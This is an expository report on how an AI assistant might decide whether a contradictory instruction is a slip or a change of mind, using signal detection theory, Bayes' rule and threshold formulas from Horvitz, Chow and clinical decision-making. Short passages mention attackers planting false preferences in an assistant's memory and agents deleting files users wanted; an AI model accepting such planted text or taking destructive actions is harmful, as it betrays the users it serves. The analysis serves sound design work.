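# Slip or Change of Mind: The Unequal Costs of Misreading a Contradictory Instruction

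## Slips, revisions and the two ways to misread them

A contradictory instruction is a request that conflicts with one the same person gave earlier. When an AI assistant that manages files, calendars or accounts receives one, the right response depends on whether the person changed their mind or typed the wrong word, which the assistant cannot observe directly. Signal detection theory, a body of mathematics that grew out of radar research, covers decisions like this, in which someone has to act on ambiguous evidence and some errors do more harm than others.

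A user tells an assistant to keep everything from 2024. An hour later, the user tells it to delete the 2024 photo folder. The assistant can delete the folder, leave it alone, or ask.

### Wrong acts and wrong plans

The word *slip* comes from the psychology of human error. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), Norman used it for an action the person did not intend, and sorted roughly 1,000 incidents by their likely causes. One person tossed a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. Computer users tried to delete a file with the editor command that deletes a line of text. In one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" in the wrong mode deleted the whole manuscript and then made the deletion impossible to undo. Some slips were instructions to another person, as when a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror said "adjust the window". In *Design Rules Based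 on Analyses of Human Error* (1983), Norman restated the definition for computer users as a case where the user's intention was proper but the result did not conform to it.

Norman did not count errors in choosing a goal or making a decision as slips. The psychologist James Reason calls these errors *mistakes*. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he classes an error as a slip or a lapse of memory if the actions did not go as planned, and as a mistake if they did but missed the goal because the plan was at fault. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose has made a mistake, even if the prescription records the result accurately.

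Giving an instruction is an act, so the distinction carries over. In this report, a *slip* is an instruction whose words do not match what its author meant when giving it. For example, the user wanted to delete the 2014 folder but typed 2024. A *revision* is an instruction that matches what its author meant and that the author intends to replace an earlier one. For example, the user looked through the photos and decided they were not worth the disk space.

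A revision can still be a mistake. Suppose the user wrongly believes that another drive holds a copy of the photos. The instruction expresses what the user meant, so if the assistant asks "Do you want to delete the 2024 folder?", the user will say yes and lose the photos. Only a question that tells the user there is no copy would help. Counting mistakes as slips would change the assistant's job from working out what a person means to judging whether the person is right, which is a much bigger and more contentious job.

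Researchers who test AI agents use these words differently. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a benchmark of web-browsing agents whose users interrupt them, uses "revision" for a follow-up that repairs an erroneous first request. *IHBench* (2026), a benchmark of voice agents, has a "correction" category with the example "Actually wait, use my work email instead", which the agent is supposed to accept without pushback. In both categories, any error is in the earlier instruction, so an agent that always obeyed the latest message would handle these cases correctly. The photo folder case is harder because the latest message may be a mistake.

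### When neither label fits

Some contradictions are neither slips nor revisions, because the user may have forgotten the earlier instruction. Reason describes how people lose track of their recent actions because they paid too little attention to remember them. Someone who quickly wrote "keep everything from 2024" between two phone calls may have no memory of it an hour later. Their request to delete the folder matches what they mean, so it is not a slip. But they are not revising an earlier decision either, since they do not know that they made one. In practice, the case depends on how they would react to a reminder. If they would say "oh, right, leave it", then deleting the folder does the same damage as carrying out a slip. If they would repeat the request, the case can be treated as a revision.

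The user may also mean both instructions, each in its own setting. "Keep everything from 2024" might have been about the archive drive, and "delete the 2024 photo folder" about the phone, which is full. *HabitusMem* (2026) tests whether an assistant's memory system keeps a preference's scope (conditional or unconditional) separate from its status (active, retracted or superseded). *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who wants brevity in short team meetings and depth in design reviews. An assistant that hears the request for brevity should narrow the old preference and keep it. In tests where two preferences held at once, the *CAPTURE* system narrowed the old preference 71% of the time. A simpler system, which replaced whatever each new claim contradicted, did so 4% of the time.

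When both instructions apply, obeying outright and holding back are both wrong, so asking has an advantage that any calculation with only two possibilities will miss. Hossain and colleagues add two other readings of a contradictory message: sarcasm, and text that an attacker has planted in a document. Planted text is a separate security problem. The analysis of slips and revisions assumes that the user wrote both messages.

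### Two errors and a third response

Apart from those exceptions, the instruction is either a revision or a slip. An assistant that cannot ask can either carry out the instruction or *hold back*, which means leaving it undone unless the person repeats it.

| | Assistant carries it out | Assistant holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction is a revision** | Correct: the folder goes, as the user wished | *Blocked revision*: the user has to repeat a request they meant |
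| **Instruction is a slip** | *Executed slip*: the user loses photos they wanted | Correct: the folder stays, and the user may never know of the error |

Each error causes extra loss compared with the correct response to the same instruction. This extra loss is $L_s$ for executing a slip instead of catching it, and $L_r$ for blocking a revision instead of obeying it at once.

The third response is to ask. The user can answer "You told me to keep everything from 2024. Delete the photo folder anyway?" in a few seconds. If the instruction was a revision, the question causes a short delay. If it was a slip, the question gives the user a chance to notice, though they may still miss it. In the van, Norman's puzzled passenger asked what the driver wanted, and the driver repeated the request to adjust the window. They repeated this exchange several times because the driver was thinking of the mirror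 and did not notice the wrong word. Waiting for the person to repeat the instruction is also unreliable, since people can repeat a slip.

### Why the two errors cost different amounts

Slips are presumably a small minority of contradictions, so an assistant has few chances to execute one, but the loss can be large when it does. It has many more chances to block a revision, which usually wastes a few seconds and causes some irritation.

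The size of $L_s$ has little to do with how careless the slip was. Reason argues that circumstances, far more than psychology, determine how much harm an error does: switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, while moving the wrong control in a nuclear power plant can contribute to a catastrophe. Most errors have no consequences. Typing 2024 for 2014 is harmless in a command to open a folder, but in a command to delete one, the loss depends on what the folder held and whether anyone can recover it. Reports collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) show that agents do sometimes delete things their users wanted.

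A single blocked revision does little harm, but the interruptions add up. In *MemoSync* (2026), a study of software developers who shared control of a coding agent's memory, participants valued having a say but wanted fewer repeated confirmations. One had told the system to prefer one style of variable name over another and thought it should store that preference without asking. Others wanted it to go ahead whenever an instruction was simple. Participants were content to answer questions when the system needed their judgment, but objected to confirming what they had already said explicitly.

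The harm from wrongly keeping a folder is usually small, but it can be large. For example, a user may want private photos deleted before handing a laptop to a buyer, and the assistant may leave the folder in place without saying so.

The losses also come at different times. The user notices a blocked revision on seeing that the folder is still there, but may not notice an executed slip for months, until somebody wants the photos. Norman found that people catch many slips in the act, some only much later, and some never. One woman poured orange juice into her coffee mug, drank it, and discovered the error only when she went to pour coffee. This delay distorts the feedback to the assistant's designer, who hears about pointless obstruction every day but about lost photos rarely and late. A designer who counted complaints without weighing them would make the assistant too ready to delete.

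### A thousand contradictions

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 contradictory instructions, of which 950 are revisions and 50 are slips. Let $L_r = 1$, the nuisance of having to repeat a request, and let $L_s = 100$. An assistant that always obeys executes all 50 slips, for a total loss of 5,000. An assistant that always holds back blocks all 950 revisions, for a total loss of 950. Both policies are crude, but always obeying produces more than five times the loss of always holding back, even though holding back misreads the user 95% of the time.

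All of these numbers are fictional. The least certain is the *base rate* of 50 in 1,000, or 5%, which is how common slips are among contradictory instructions before anyone looks at the evidence in a particular case. No measured base rate for AI assistants has turned up, though several studies count similar things.

Norman declined to give percentages for his own collection because he thought they would mislead, since observers record errors selectively. Hossain and colleagues built their test conversations to a design, so the mix of cases doesn't reflect users' habits. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) compared developers' prompts with their stated intentions. In 27% to 38% of conversations, depending on the experimental group, more than half of the prompts did not match those intentions. The figure combines people who failed to express an intention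 with people whose intention had shifted, and the two are hard to tell apart.

Hospitals have better records, because doctors enter drug orders into a computer and later cancel some of them. In *Identifying and Quantifying Medication Errors*, Koppel, Leonard, Localio and colleagues (2008) interviewed doctors about 114 orders they had stopped within two hours of placing them, and a pharmacist or physician independently reviewed each order. Two-thirds of the orders stopped within 45 minutes had been inappropriate, for example the wrong drug or dose, as had 55% of all those stopped within two hours. A doctor who cancels a bad order is making a revision, so the study shows how often a quick reversal corrects an earlier error, but not how often the reversal is itself the error.

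Hickman, Quist, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Outpatient CPOE Orders Discontinued Due to 'Erroneous Entry'*, counted 250,806 drug orders over four months and found that prescribers had withdrawn 1,133 of them, or 0.45%, as entered in error. The most common reason was an order for the wrong patient. This rate is per instruction and covers only the errors that somebody noticed. The rate per contradiction could be far higher, since most sound instructions contradict nothing. At the same 0.45% rate, 10,000 instructions to an assistant would include 45 slips. Suppose 15 of them contradict something the user said earlier. If users also reverse themselves on purpose 285 times, slips make up 15 of 300 contradictions, or 5%. If users reverse themselves on purpose only 30 times, slips make up a third. The share of contradictions that are slips therefore depends as much on how often people change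 their minds as on how often they slip, and it will differ between users.

The base rate is only a starting point, because the assistant also knows something about the case in front of it. Suppose that earlier in the day the user had complained about duplicates in the 2014 photo folder. That makes a typing error more plausible. To find out how much more, count. Say that such a complaint precedes 30 of the 50 slips (60%) and 38 of the 950 revisions (4%). The assistant now knows that it is dealing with one of those 68 cases, and 30 of the 68 are slips. The probability of a slip has risen from 5% to 44%. That new figure is the *updated probability*. The same sum in symbols is Bayes' rule:

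$$P(\text{slip} \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.05}{0.60 \times 0.05 + 0.04 \times 0.95} \approx 0.44$$

Evidence can also point towards a revision. If the user writes "I know I said to keep 2024, but delete the photo folder", they have the earlier instruction in mind, so a typing error is very unlikely. The table assumes that 380 revisions and one slip come with such a remark.

| What the assistant knows | Revisions | Slips | Probability of a slip |
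|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the instructions conflict | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| The user had complained about the 2014 folder | 38 | 30 | 44% |
| The user mentions the earlier instruction | 380 | 1 | 0.3% |

The complaint about the 2014 folder is strong evidence of a slip, because such complaints are 15 times as common before slips as before revisions. A revision is still more likely, at 56%, because revisions outnumbered slips by 19 to 1 before the complaint was taken into account. Whether 56% is enough to justify deleting the folder depends on how the loss from wrongly deleting it compares with the loss from wrongly keeping it.

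## Theory: the threshold when the assistant must either obey or hold back

Take an assistant that cannot ask. It has read the instruction to delete the 2024 photo folder, along with whatever else it knows about the user, and it puts the probability of a revision at $p$. Obeying does harm only if the instruction is a slip, which has probability $1-p$ and an extra loss of $L_s$. The *expected loss* from obeying, meaning the average over many cases with the same evidence, is therefore $(1-p)L_s$. Holding back does harm only if the instruction is a revision, so its expected loss is $pL_r$. The assistant should obey when obeying has the smaller expected loss:

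$$(1-p)\,L_s < p\,L_r$$

Adding $pL_s$ to both sides gives $L_s < p\,(L_s + L_r)$, and dividing by $L_s + L_r$ gives the rule:

$$p > \frac{L_s}{L_s + L_r}$$

The fraction on the right is the *threshold*. With $L_s = 100$ and $L_r = 1$, it is 100/101, or about 99%.

For the user who had complained about duplicates in the 2014 folder, the probability of a revision was 56%, which is below the threshold. Deleting the folder has an expected loss of 0.44 × 100 = 44, and leaving it has an expected loss of 0.56. The assistant should leave the folder alone, even though the user probably meant what they wrote. If the user had instead written "I know I said to keep 2024, but delete the photo folder", the probability of a revision would be 380/381, or 99.7%. That is just above the threshold, so the assistant should delete the folder.

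The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If an executed slip is as bad as a blocked revision, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and if it is 19 times as bad, 95%. When 5% of conflicting instructions are slips and the assistant has no evidence beyond the conflict itself, the probability of a revision is 95%. The assistant should then obey if an executed slip is less than 19 times as bad as a blocked revision, and hold back if it is more than 19 times as bad.

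### The same rule as a test of the evidence

The probability $p$ combines the base rate with the evidence about the present case. To separate them, write the rule in terms of odds. The odds of a revision are $p/(1-p)$, and the rule becomes $p/(1-p) > L_s/L_r$. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the instruction is a revision than if it is a slip. So the assistant should obey when

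$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{P(\text{slip})}{P(\text{revision})} \times \frac{L_s}{L_r}$$

The right-hand side is the required likelihood ratio, $\beta$. It uses the probabilities from before the assistant looks at the evidence. In the example, $\beta$ is (50/950) × 100, or about 5.3.

The thousand contradictions show the rule at work. Suppose no message comes with both the complaint about 2014 and the remark about the earlier instruction. The contradictions then fall into three groups:

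| Evidence | Revisions | Slips | Likelihood ratio | Loss from obeying | Loss from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user mentions the earlier instruction | 380 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 380 |
| The user had complained about the 2014 folder | 38 | 30 | 0.07 | 3,000 | 38 |
| Neither | 532 | 19 | 1.5 | 1,900 | 532 |

The likelihood ratio exceeds 5.3 only for users who mention the earlier instruction. If the assistant obeys them and holds back with everyone else, the total loss is 100 + 38 + 532 = 670. The loss would be 950 if it always held back and 5,000 if it always obeyed. No policy based on this evidence can do better, because each group already contributes the smaller of its two possible losses.

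The general proof works the same way. Tanner (1961) gives a short version in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data* and credits it to Fox. An observer chooses which inputs to answer "yes" to, aiming to maximize the probability of a correct "yes" minus $W$ times the probability of a false "yes". Including an input either raises or lowers this total, so the best set contains exactly the inputs that raise it, which are those with a likelihood ratio of at least $W$. For the assistant, "yes" means obeying, and $W$ is $\beta$.

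The engineers Peterson, Birdsall and Fox worked out the theory for radio receivers in *The theory of signal detectability* (1954). Their observer watches a varying voltage and must decide whether it contains a signal or only noise. They found that, under each of several definitions of "best" then in use, the best receiver computes the likelihood ratio. The observer must still choose how high the ratio has to be before answering "yes", and that choice depends on the base rate, the relative importance of the errors and the rate of false alarms the observer can accept. Tanner and Swets applied the theory to human vision, also in 1954, and Green and Swets published the book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* in 1966.

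Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* derives the likelihood-ratio rule with explicit payoffs and applies it to airport baggage screening. Weapons are rare, which raises the threshold of evidence for stopping a bag, but missing a bomb is far worse than searching an innocent suitcase, which lowers it. The assistant faces a similar conflict. Most contradictions are revisions, which favours obeying, but carrying out a slip causes a large loss, which favours holding back. In the example, the losses favour holding back by a factor of 100, which outweighs the factor of 19 by which the base rate favours obeying.

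In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied the calculation to a software assistant. LookOut, a Microsoft research program, read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar or do nothing. (It could also ask, which adds two further thresholds.) Horvitz assigns a utility to each of the four combinations of action and goal, plots the expected utility of acting and of not acting against the probability of the goal, and finds the probability $p^*$ at which the two lines cross. In Horvitz's notation $A$ is acting, $G$ is the user having the goal, and ¬ means "not". Solving for the crossing point gives

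$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)] + [u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)]}$$

If the goal is to have the folder deleted, the numerator is $L_s$, the utility of leaving the folder alone after a slip minus the utility of deleting it. The other bracket is $L_r$, what the user loses when the assistant blocks a revision. The threshold is therefore $p^* = L_s/(L_s+L_r)$. Because the formula contains only differences between outcomes, the designer only has to decide how much worse it is to get a case wrong than to get it right.

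LookOut's user had not told it to do anything, so it had to guess what the user wanted from somebody else's email. A user who types "delete the 2024 photo folder" has given strong evidence of wanting the folder gone, so the file assistant starts with a much higher probability that the user wants the action. It also needs a higher probability before it acts, because deleting a folder by mistake does more damage than opening a calendar by mistake.

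### When the evidence comes in degrees

Real evidence varies by degree and doesn't sort users neatly into three groups. It includes how emphatic the wording is, how recent the earlier instruction is, and how much the folder looks like something the user would throw away. Suppose the assistant combines these into one score, $x$, that tends to be higher for revisions. The standard model in signal detection theory gives slips and revisions each a bell curve of scores, with the same spread. The curve for slips centres on 0 and the curve for revisions centres on $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), measured in standard deviations. This distance is the *discriminability* of the evidence. The curves coincide at $d' = 0$, which makes the score useless for telling slips from revisions, and they barely overlap at $d' = 3$.

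Dividing the height of the revision curve at $x$ by the height of the slip curve gives the likelihood ratio for that score:

$$\frac{e^{-(x-d')^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{\,d'x - d'^2/2}$$

Setting this equal to $\beta$, taking logarithms and solving for $x$ gives the score above which the assistant should obey:

$$\text{cut-off} = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}$$

$d'/2$ is the midpoint between the curves, which would be the best cut-off if slips were as common as revisions and both errors were equally harmful. Landy notes that the base rate and the payoffs shift the cut-off separately, and that the shifts add. With $d' = 2$, the midpoint is 1. The rarity of slips lowers the cut-off by 1.47 and the greater harm of executing one raises it by 2.30, so the final cut-off is 1.83.

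At that cut-off, 3.4% of slips score high enough for the assistant to execute them, or about 1.7 out of 50. About 43% of revisions fall short, or 411 out of 950. The loss is 168 + 411 = 579. The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger evidence:

| $d'$ | Cut-off | Slips executed (of 50) | Revisions blocked (of 950) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.16 | 0.8 | 833 | 910 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.7 | 411 | 579 |
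| 3 | 2.05 | 1.0 | 163 | 263 |

When the evidence is weak ($d' = 1$), moving the cut-off helps little. Even the best cut-off blocks 88% of revisions and saves only 40 compared with always holding back. Improving the evidence to $d' = 2$ saves another 331.

Good evidence helps little if the cut-off is badly chosen. An assistant with $d' = 2$ and a cut-off at the midpoint executes about 8 slips and blocks 151 revisions, for a loss of about 944, almost the same as if it ignored the evidence and always held back. Choosing the cut-off that gives the fewest errors, −0.47, is even worse. The assistant then reads 96% of users correctly, but it executes 34 slips and blocks 6 revisions, for a loss of about 3,400. With the cut-off at 1.83, it misreads ten times as many users, but its loss is about a sixth as large.

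The analysis assumes that the scores follow bell curves, but Tanner points out that it also works for other distributions, as long as some rescaling that preserves the order of the scores turns them into bell curves. Unequal spreads are a bigger problem. If the scores of revisions vary more than those of slips, a revision may be the more likely explanation of both very low and very high scores, and then no single cut-off is optimal. The likelihood-ratio rule is still optimal, because Fox's proof does not depend on the curves' shape.

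### A floor under the two error rates

The available evidence limits how far an assistant can reduce both kinds of error at once. Let $a$ be the share of slips it executes and $b$ the share of revisions it blocks. Always obeying gives $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, while always holding back gives $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. In both cases $a + b = 1$, and evidence is useful to the extent that it allows a lower sum.

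How much lower depends on the *total variation distance* between the evidence that accompanies slips and the evidence that accompanies revisions. This distance is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any set of evidence. It is 0 if slips and revisions produce the same evidence equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same evidence. In the thousand contradictions, the difference is greatest for "no complaint about the 2014 folder", which holds for 96% of revisions and 40% of slips, so the distance is 0.56.

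Now let an assistant obey on some collection of evidence. Then $b$ is 1 minus the probability that a revision falls in the collection, and $a$ is the probability that a slip does. Their sum is 1 minus the difference between those two probabilities. Since that difference cannot exceed the distance,

$$a + b \ge 1 - \text{distance}$$

In the example the floor is 0.44. An assistant reaches it by obeying everyone who had not complained, which executes 40% of slips and blocks 4% of revisions. For the bell curves, the floor is 0.62 at $d' = 1$ and 0.32 at $d' = 2$. At $d' = 1$, then, an assistant that executes only 5% of slips must block at least 57% of revisions, however cleverly its designer sets the rule. (With bell curves the actual figure is 74%.)

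Hossain and colleagues prove this bound for a different pair of errors: storing a false preference that an attacker has planted in an assistant's memory, and rejecting a genuine change of preference. They apply it to rules that use only the time since the user last confirmed the old preference and the channel the new claim came through. An attacker who controls a document can time the planted claim to resemble a real update. A closer imitation reduces the distance and raises the bound, which was about 0.66 in their test data.

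Their formal definition of a genuine update excludes typing errors, but the inequality also applies to slips. The proof requires only two probability distributions over the evidence, so it holds whether an attacker or a tired user produced the false instructions.

The worst-case analysis does not carry over. Hossain and colleagues also bound the errors against the most damaging attacker, who may know the defence and adapt to it. Nobody designs slips to get past an assistant. They come from neighbouring keys, similar names and lapses of attention, and these sources do not change when the assistant starts checking for them. A designer can study past slips, estimate their distribution and use the likelihood-ratio rule with $\beta = 1$, which reaches the floor exactly. A defender who does not know the attacker's method cannot use such a rule. Slips can still be hard to detect, even though no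 one intends them. "Delete the 2024 photo folder" is an ordinary command whether or not the user meant 2014, so the words alone may hardly distinguish the two cases.

In a second theorem in the same paper, Hossain and colleagues prove that a rule with access to the full history can always do at least as well as one restricted to a few features, and can do strictly better if the history sometimes reverses the verdict those features would support. This also applies to slips. Two users might each tell an assistant to keep everything, then send identically worded deletion requests an hour later. The only difference is that one of them had been complaining about the 2014 folder that morning. An assistant that reads only the original instruction and the deletion request must treat both cases alike.

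The floor doesn't show where to set the threshold, because it weights the two error rates equally. In the example, the policy that reaches the floor is to obey everyone who had not complained. It executes 20 slips and blocks 38 revisions, for a loss of 2,038. The best policy has a loss of 670, even though its error rates of 2% and 60% add up to 0.62.

### What the rule takes for granted

The threshold formula needs *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that of the instructions the assistant rates as 99% likely to be revisions, 99 in 100 should be revisions. Calibration matters most when the threshold is close to certainty. Suppose the assistant assigns 99.5% to a class of instructions of which only 97% are revisions. It obeys them all, including three slips in every hundred, for a loss of 300. Holding back would have meant a loss of 97, so an error of 2.5 percentage points has tripled the loss.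 The memory system that Hossain and colleagues built had an average calibration error of 4.7 points, which is small by ordinary standards but several times the one-point gap between a 99% threshold and certainty.

Checking calibration at this level is slow because a designer needs a few hundred cases to tell a slip rate of 1% from one of 3%, and it may take months to learn what each user meant. If the assistant's score at least ranks cases correctly, the designer can partly avoid this problem by ignoring the stated probabilities and choosing the cut-off that would have produced the smallest loss on past cases. This method still requires records of what users meant, and the cut-off will reflect the old base rate.

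The required likelihood ratio also depends on the base rate of slips. For a user whose contradictions are slips a third of the time, it rises from 5.3 to 50. The remark "I know I said to keep 2024" has a likelihood ratio of 20, so it would no longer be enough to justify deleting the folder.

The rule also needs the losses, which nobody knows precisely. Fortunately, it tolerates moderate errors in them. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, examined experiments that pay people for correct answers in order to make them choose the best cut-off. They argue that such payments are feeble instructions, because a person can move the cut-off a fair distance and earn almost the same amount. They call this a *flat maximum*. It is a nuisance for an experimenter, but it helps a designer who has to guess. The next table assumes that $d' = 2$ and that $L_s$ is really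 100, and shows what happens when the designer sets the cut-off using a different figure:

| Designer's figure for $L_s$ | Slips executed (of 50) | Revisions blocked (of 950) | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.4 | 89 | 1,331 |
| 50 | 3.4 | 288 | 632 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 411 | 579 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 542 | 615 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 795 | 802 |

Setting $L_s$ too high or too low by a factor of two adds less than 10% to the loss. Setting it ten times too high adds 39%, while setting it ten times too low more than doubles the loss. Overestimating the harm of a slip is safer in this example because an overly cautious assistant can lose at most 950, while an overly obedient one can lose 5,000.

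The total also assumes that every blocked revision does the same harm. That may be reasonable for the first few. By the four-hundredth, the user may have stopped using the assistant or started sending every request twice. If they send everything twice, repetition no longer shows that they meant the request, and the assistant will carry out slips it would otherwise have caught.

Finally, the formula requires both losses to be on one scale, although one consists of photographs and the other of seconds and irritation. Hossain and colleagues faced a similar problem in measuring the loss from asking a question. Their theory expresses this loss in units of error, but they measured it as a drop in the usefulness of the assistant's response. They had not shown that the two units match, so they did not treat their figures as a test of the theorem.

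LookOut's users could choose a threshold directly, but as Horvitz observes, a threshold chosen this way still implies a set of utilities. Someone who picks 90% is treating an executed slip as nine times as bad as a blocked revision, whether or not they have thought about the exchange rate. A designer can check a threshold by working backwards in this way. If 99% seems about right, they can ask whether they would really make 99 people repeat themselves to save one person's folder.

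Some people would refuse the trade on principle, for instance because they doubt that a person's autonomy can be weighed against other losses. Others might accept the weighing but object to averaging over cases. Winterfeldt and Edwards defend expected value against the complaint that it suits only repeated gambles, arguing that people apply any strategy repeatedly. An assistant does apply its threshold repeatedly, but often to different people. For example, if one user loses the photos and 99 others each save a few seconds, this is roughly an even exchange under the formula.

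### Capping one error instead

When the losses are hard to put numbers on, a designer can set a limit on one error rate and make the other as low as possible. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best way to do this is again a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. Only the way the designer finds the cut-off changes. Peterson and colleagues included this criterion among the definitions of "best" that their receiver satisfied.

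Suppose the designer decides that the assistant may execute at most 5% of slips. On the bell curve for slips, 5% of scores lie above 1.64, so the cut-off is 1.64. This calculation doesn't require the base rate, the losses or the position of the curve for revisions. That position affects only the share of revisions the assistant blocks, which is 36% at $d' = 2$ and 74% at $d' = 1$. Tightening the cap to 1% raises these shares to 63% and 91%.

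The designer can also cap the other error, blocking revisions. If an assistant with $d' = 2$ may block no more than 5% of revisions, it must execute about 36% of slips, or 18 out of 50. That rate looks reckless for an assistant that deletes photo folders, but it could suit one that only opens them.

A cap has two weaknesses. First, it counts slips without regard to size, so an assistant could satisfy a 1% limit by catching 99 trivial slips and executing the one that deletes a family archive. Separate caps for different kinds of action would reduce this problem, but choosing them would again require ranking the harms. Second, a cap implies a judgment about how much worse an executed slip is than a blocked revision, and that ratio changes with the quality of the evidence. At the 5% base rate, a limit of 1% on executed slips is the best policy for someone who puts the ratio at 270 if $d' = 2$,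 or at 118 if $d' = 1$.

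## Theory: the threshold when the assistant can also ask

Suppose the assistant can ask whether the user meant the instruction, and for now that the answer is always right. A user who meant it says yes, and a user who made a slip notices it and says no. In both cases, the only loss from asking is $k$, the time, interruption and annoyance of one question.

| | Loss if it is a revision | Loss if it is a slip | Expected loss |
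|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | $L_r$ | 0 | $pL_r$ |
| Ask | $k$ | $k$ | $k$ |
| Carry it out | 0 | $L_s$ | $(1-p)L_s$ |

Asking beats holding back when $k < pL_r$, and it beats obeying when $k < (1-p)L_s$. The assistant should therefore ask when

$$\frac{k}{L_r} < p < 1 - \frac{k}{L_s}$$

The assistant should hold back below this range and obey above it, so there are now two thresholds instead of one. If answering a question is a fifth as annoying as repeating a request, then $k = 0.2$, and with $L_r = 1$ and $L_s = 100$ the range runs from 0.2 to 0.998. All three groups in the thousand contradictions fall inside it, including the users who wrote "I know I said to keep 2024", at 99.7%. Asking all 1,000 users gives a total loss of 200, compared with 670 under the best rule without questions.

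### Horvitz's three lines

Horvitz reaches the two thresholds by adding a line to the graph for LookOut, the scheduling assistant. As the probability that the user has the goal rises, the expected utility of doing nothing falls and that of acting rises. Asking, which Horvitz calls dialog and writes $D$, gives a third line:

$$eu(D) = p\,u(D,G) + (1-p)\,u(D,\neg G)$$

When the user lacks the goal, a needless question usually does less harm than an unwanted action. When the user has the goal, a question is usually worse than simply getting on with it. The asking line therefore starts above the acting line and ends below it. If it is the highest line somewhere in the middle, it crosses the inaction line at one probability and the acting line at another. Solving for those crossings gives

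$$p^*_{\neg A,D} = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(D,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(D,\neg G)] + [u(D,G) - u(\neg A,G)]}$$

$$p^*_{D,A} = \frac{u(D,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{[u(D,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)] + [u(A,G) - u(D,G)]}$$

For the photo folder, the differences in the first formula are $k$ and $L_r - k$, so it equals $k/L_r$. The differences in the second are $L_s - k$ and $k$, so it equals $1 - k/L_s$.

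LookOut behaved accordingly. When it was confident, an animated character announced that it had prepared a calendar view or a tentative appointment, and when it was less confident, the character asked whether the user wanted one. If the user was too busy to answer, the character waited for a time that depended on how probable the goal was, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A file assistant should likewise have a default for when its question goes unanswered, and for a deletion the natural default is to leave the folder alone.

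### The most a question can be worth

As $k$ rises, the two thresholds move towards each other. They meet when $k/L_r = 1 - k/L_s$, which gives

$$k_{\max} = \frac{L_s L_r}{L_s + L_r}$$

The assistant should never ask when the cost of asking is $k_{\max}$ or more. In the example, $k_{\max}$ is 100/101, or about 0.99, and it stays below 1 even if the photos are so precious that $L_s = 10{,}000$. Because the assistant can protect the photos by holding back, a question only helps it avoid obstructing people who meant what they said, so asking is never worth more than $L_r$. A question is worth much more if leaving the folder in place is also harmful, as it is for the user about to hand over a laptop. With $L_r = 50$ and $L_s = 100$, $k_{\max}$ is about 33.

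The cost of asking also depends on when the assistant asks. Horvitz measured how long people spent reading a message before they opened the calendar, and had LookOut wait about that long before making its offer. If an agent is working through a long job while its user is asleep, a question that takes seconds to answer may hold up the job until morning, and $k$ has to include the wait.

Medicine has used the same arithmetic for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold for a physician who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, applied these thresholds to feverish patients in rural Burkina Faso. They note that the range of probabilities in which testing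 makes sense widens with the test's accuracy and narrows with its cost, and they calculate a "maximal test cost" above which testing is never worthwhile. For children under five in the dry season, the maximum was €0.85 and the test cost €0.71, so testing was worthwhile only for probabilities of malaria between 1.0% and 2.8%. The actual probability was 3.2%, so the best choice was to treat without testing. In the rainy season the test was worse at distinguishing malaria from other fevers, the maximum fell to €0.44, and no probability justified the test.

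### Chow's rule

Engineers met the problem in machines that read printed characters. A machine that could not tell a 3 from an 8 could reject the character and pass it to a person. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for rejecting. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states that, with two classes, the rule is to reject whenever the probability of the more likely class is below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection.

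If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$, the threshold is $1 - c$. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the example of $c = 0.2$, for which the classifier declines to decide if the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. They assume that $c$ is below 0.5, since at 0.5 a coin toss would do as well as rejecting. The thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 follow from the formulas above with $L_s = L_r = 1$, so Chow's rule is the special case in which the two errors are equally bad. Raising $L_s$ to 100 leaves the lower threshold at 0.2 and moves the upper one from 0.8 to 0.998.

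Charoenphakdee and colleagues also note that a classifier following this rule doesn't need exact probabilities. It needs only to determine whether the probability exceeds each of the two thresholds, and they train one classifier for each comparison. The file assistant can therefore treat 30% and 95% alike, but it still has to recognise when the probability exceeds 99.8%. Overestimating the probability there leads to larger losses than underestimating it. If the assistant carries out instructions of which only 97% are revisions, it loses an average of 3 per instruction, compared with 0.2 for asking. If it asks about instructions that are almost certainly revisions, it loses 0.2 on each.

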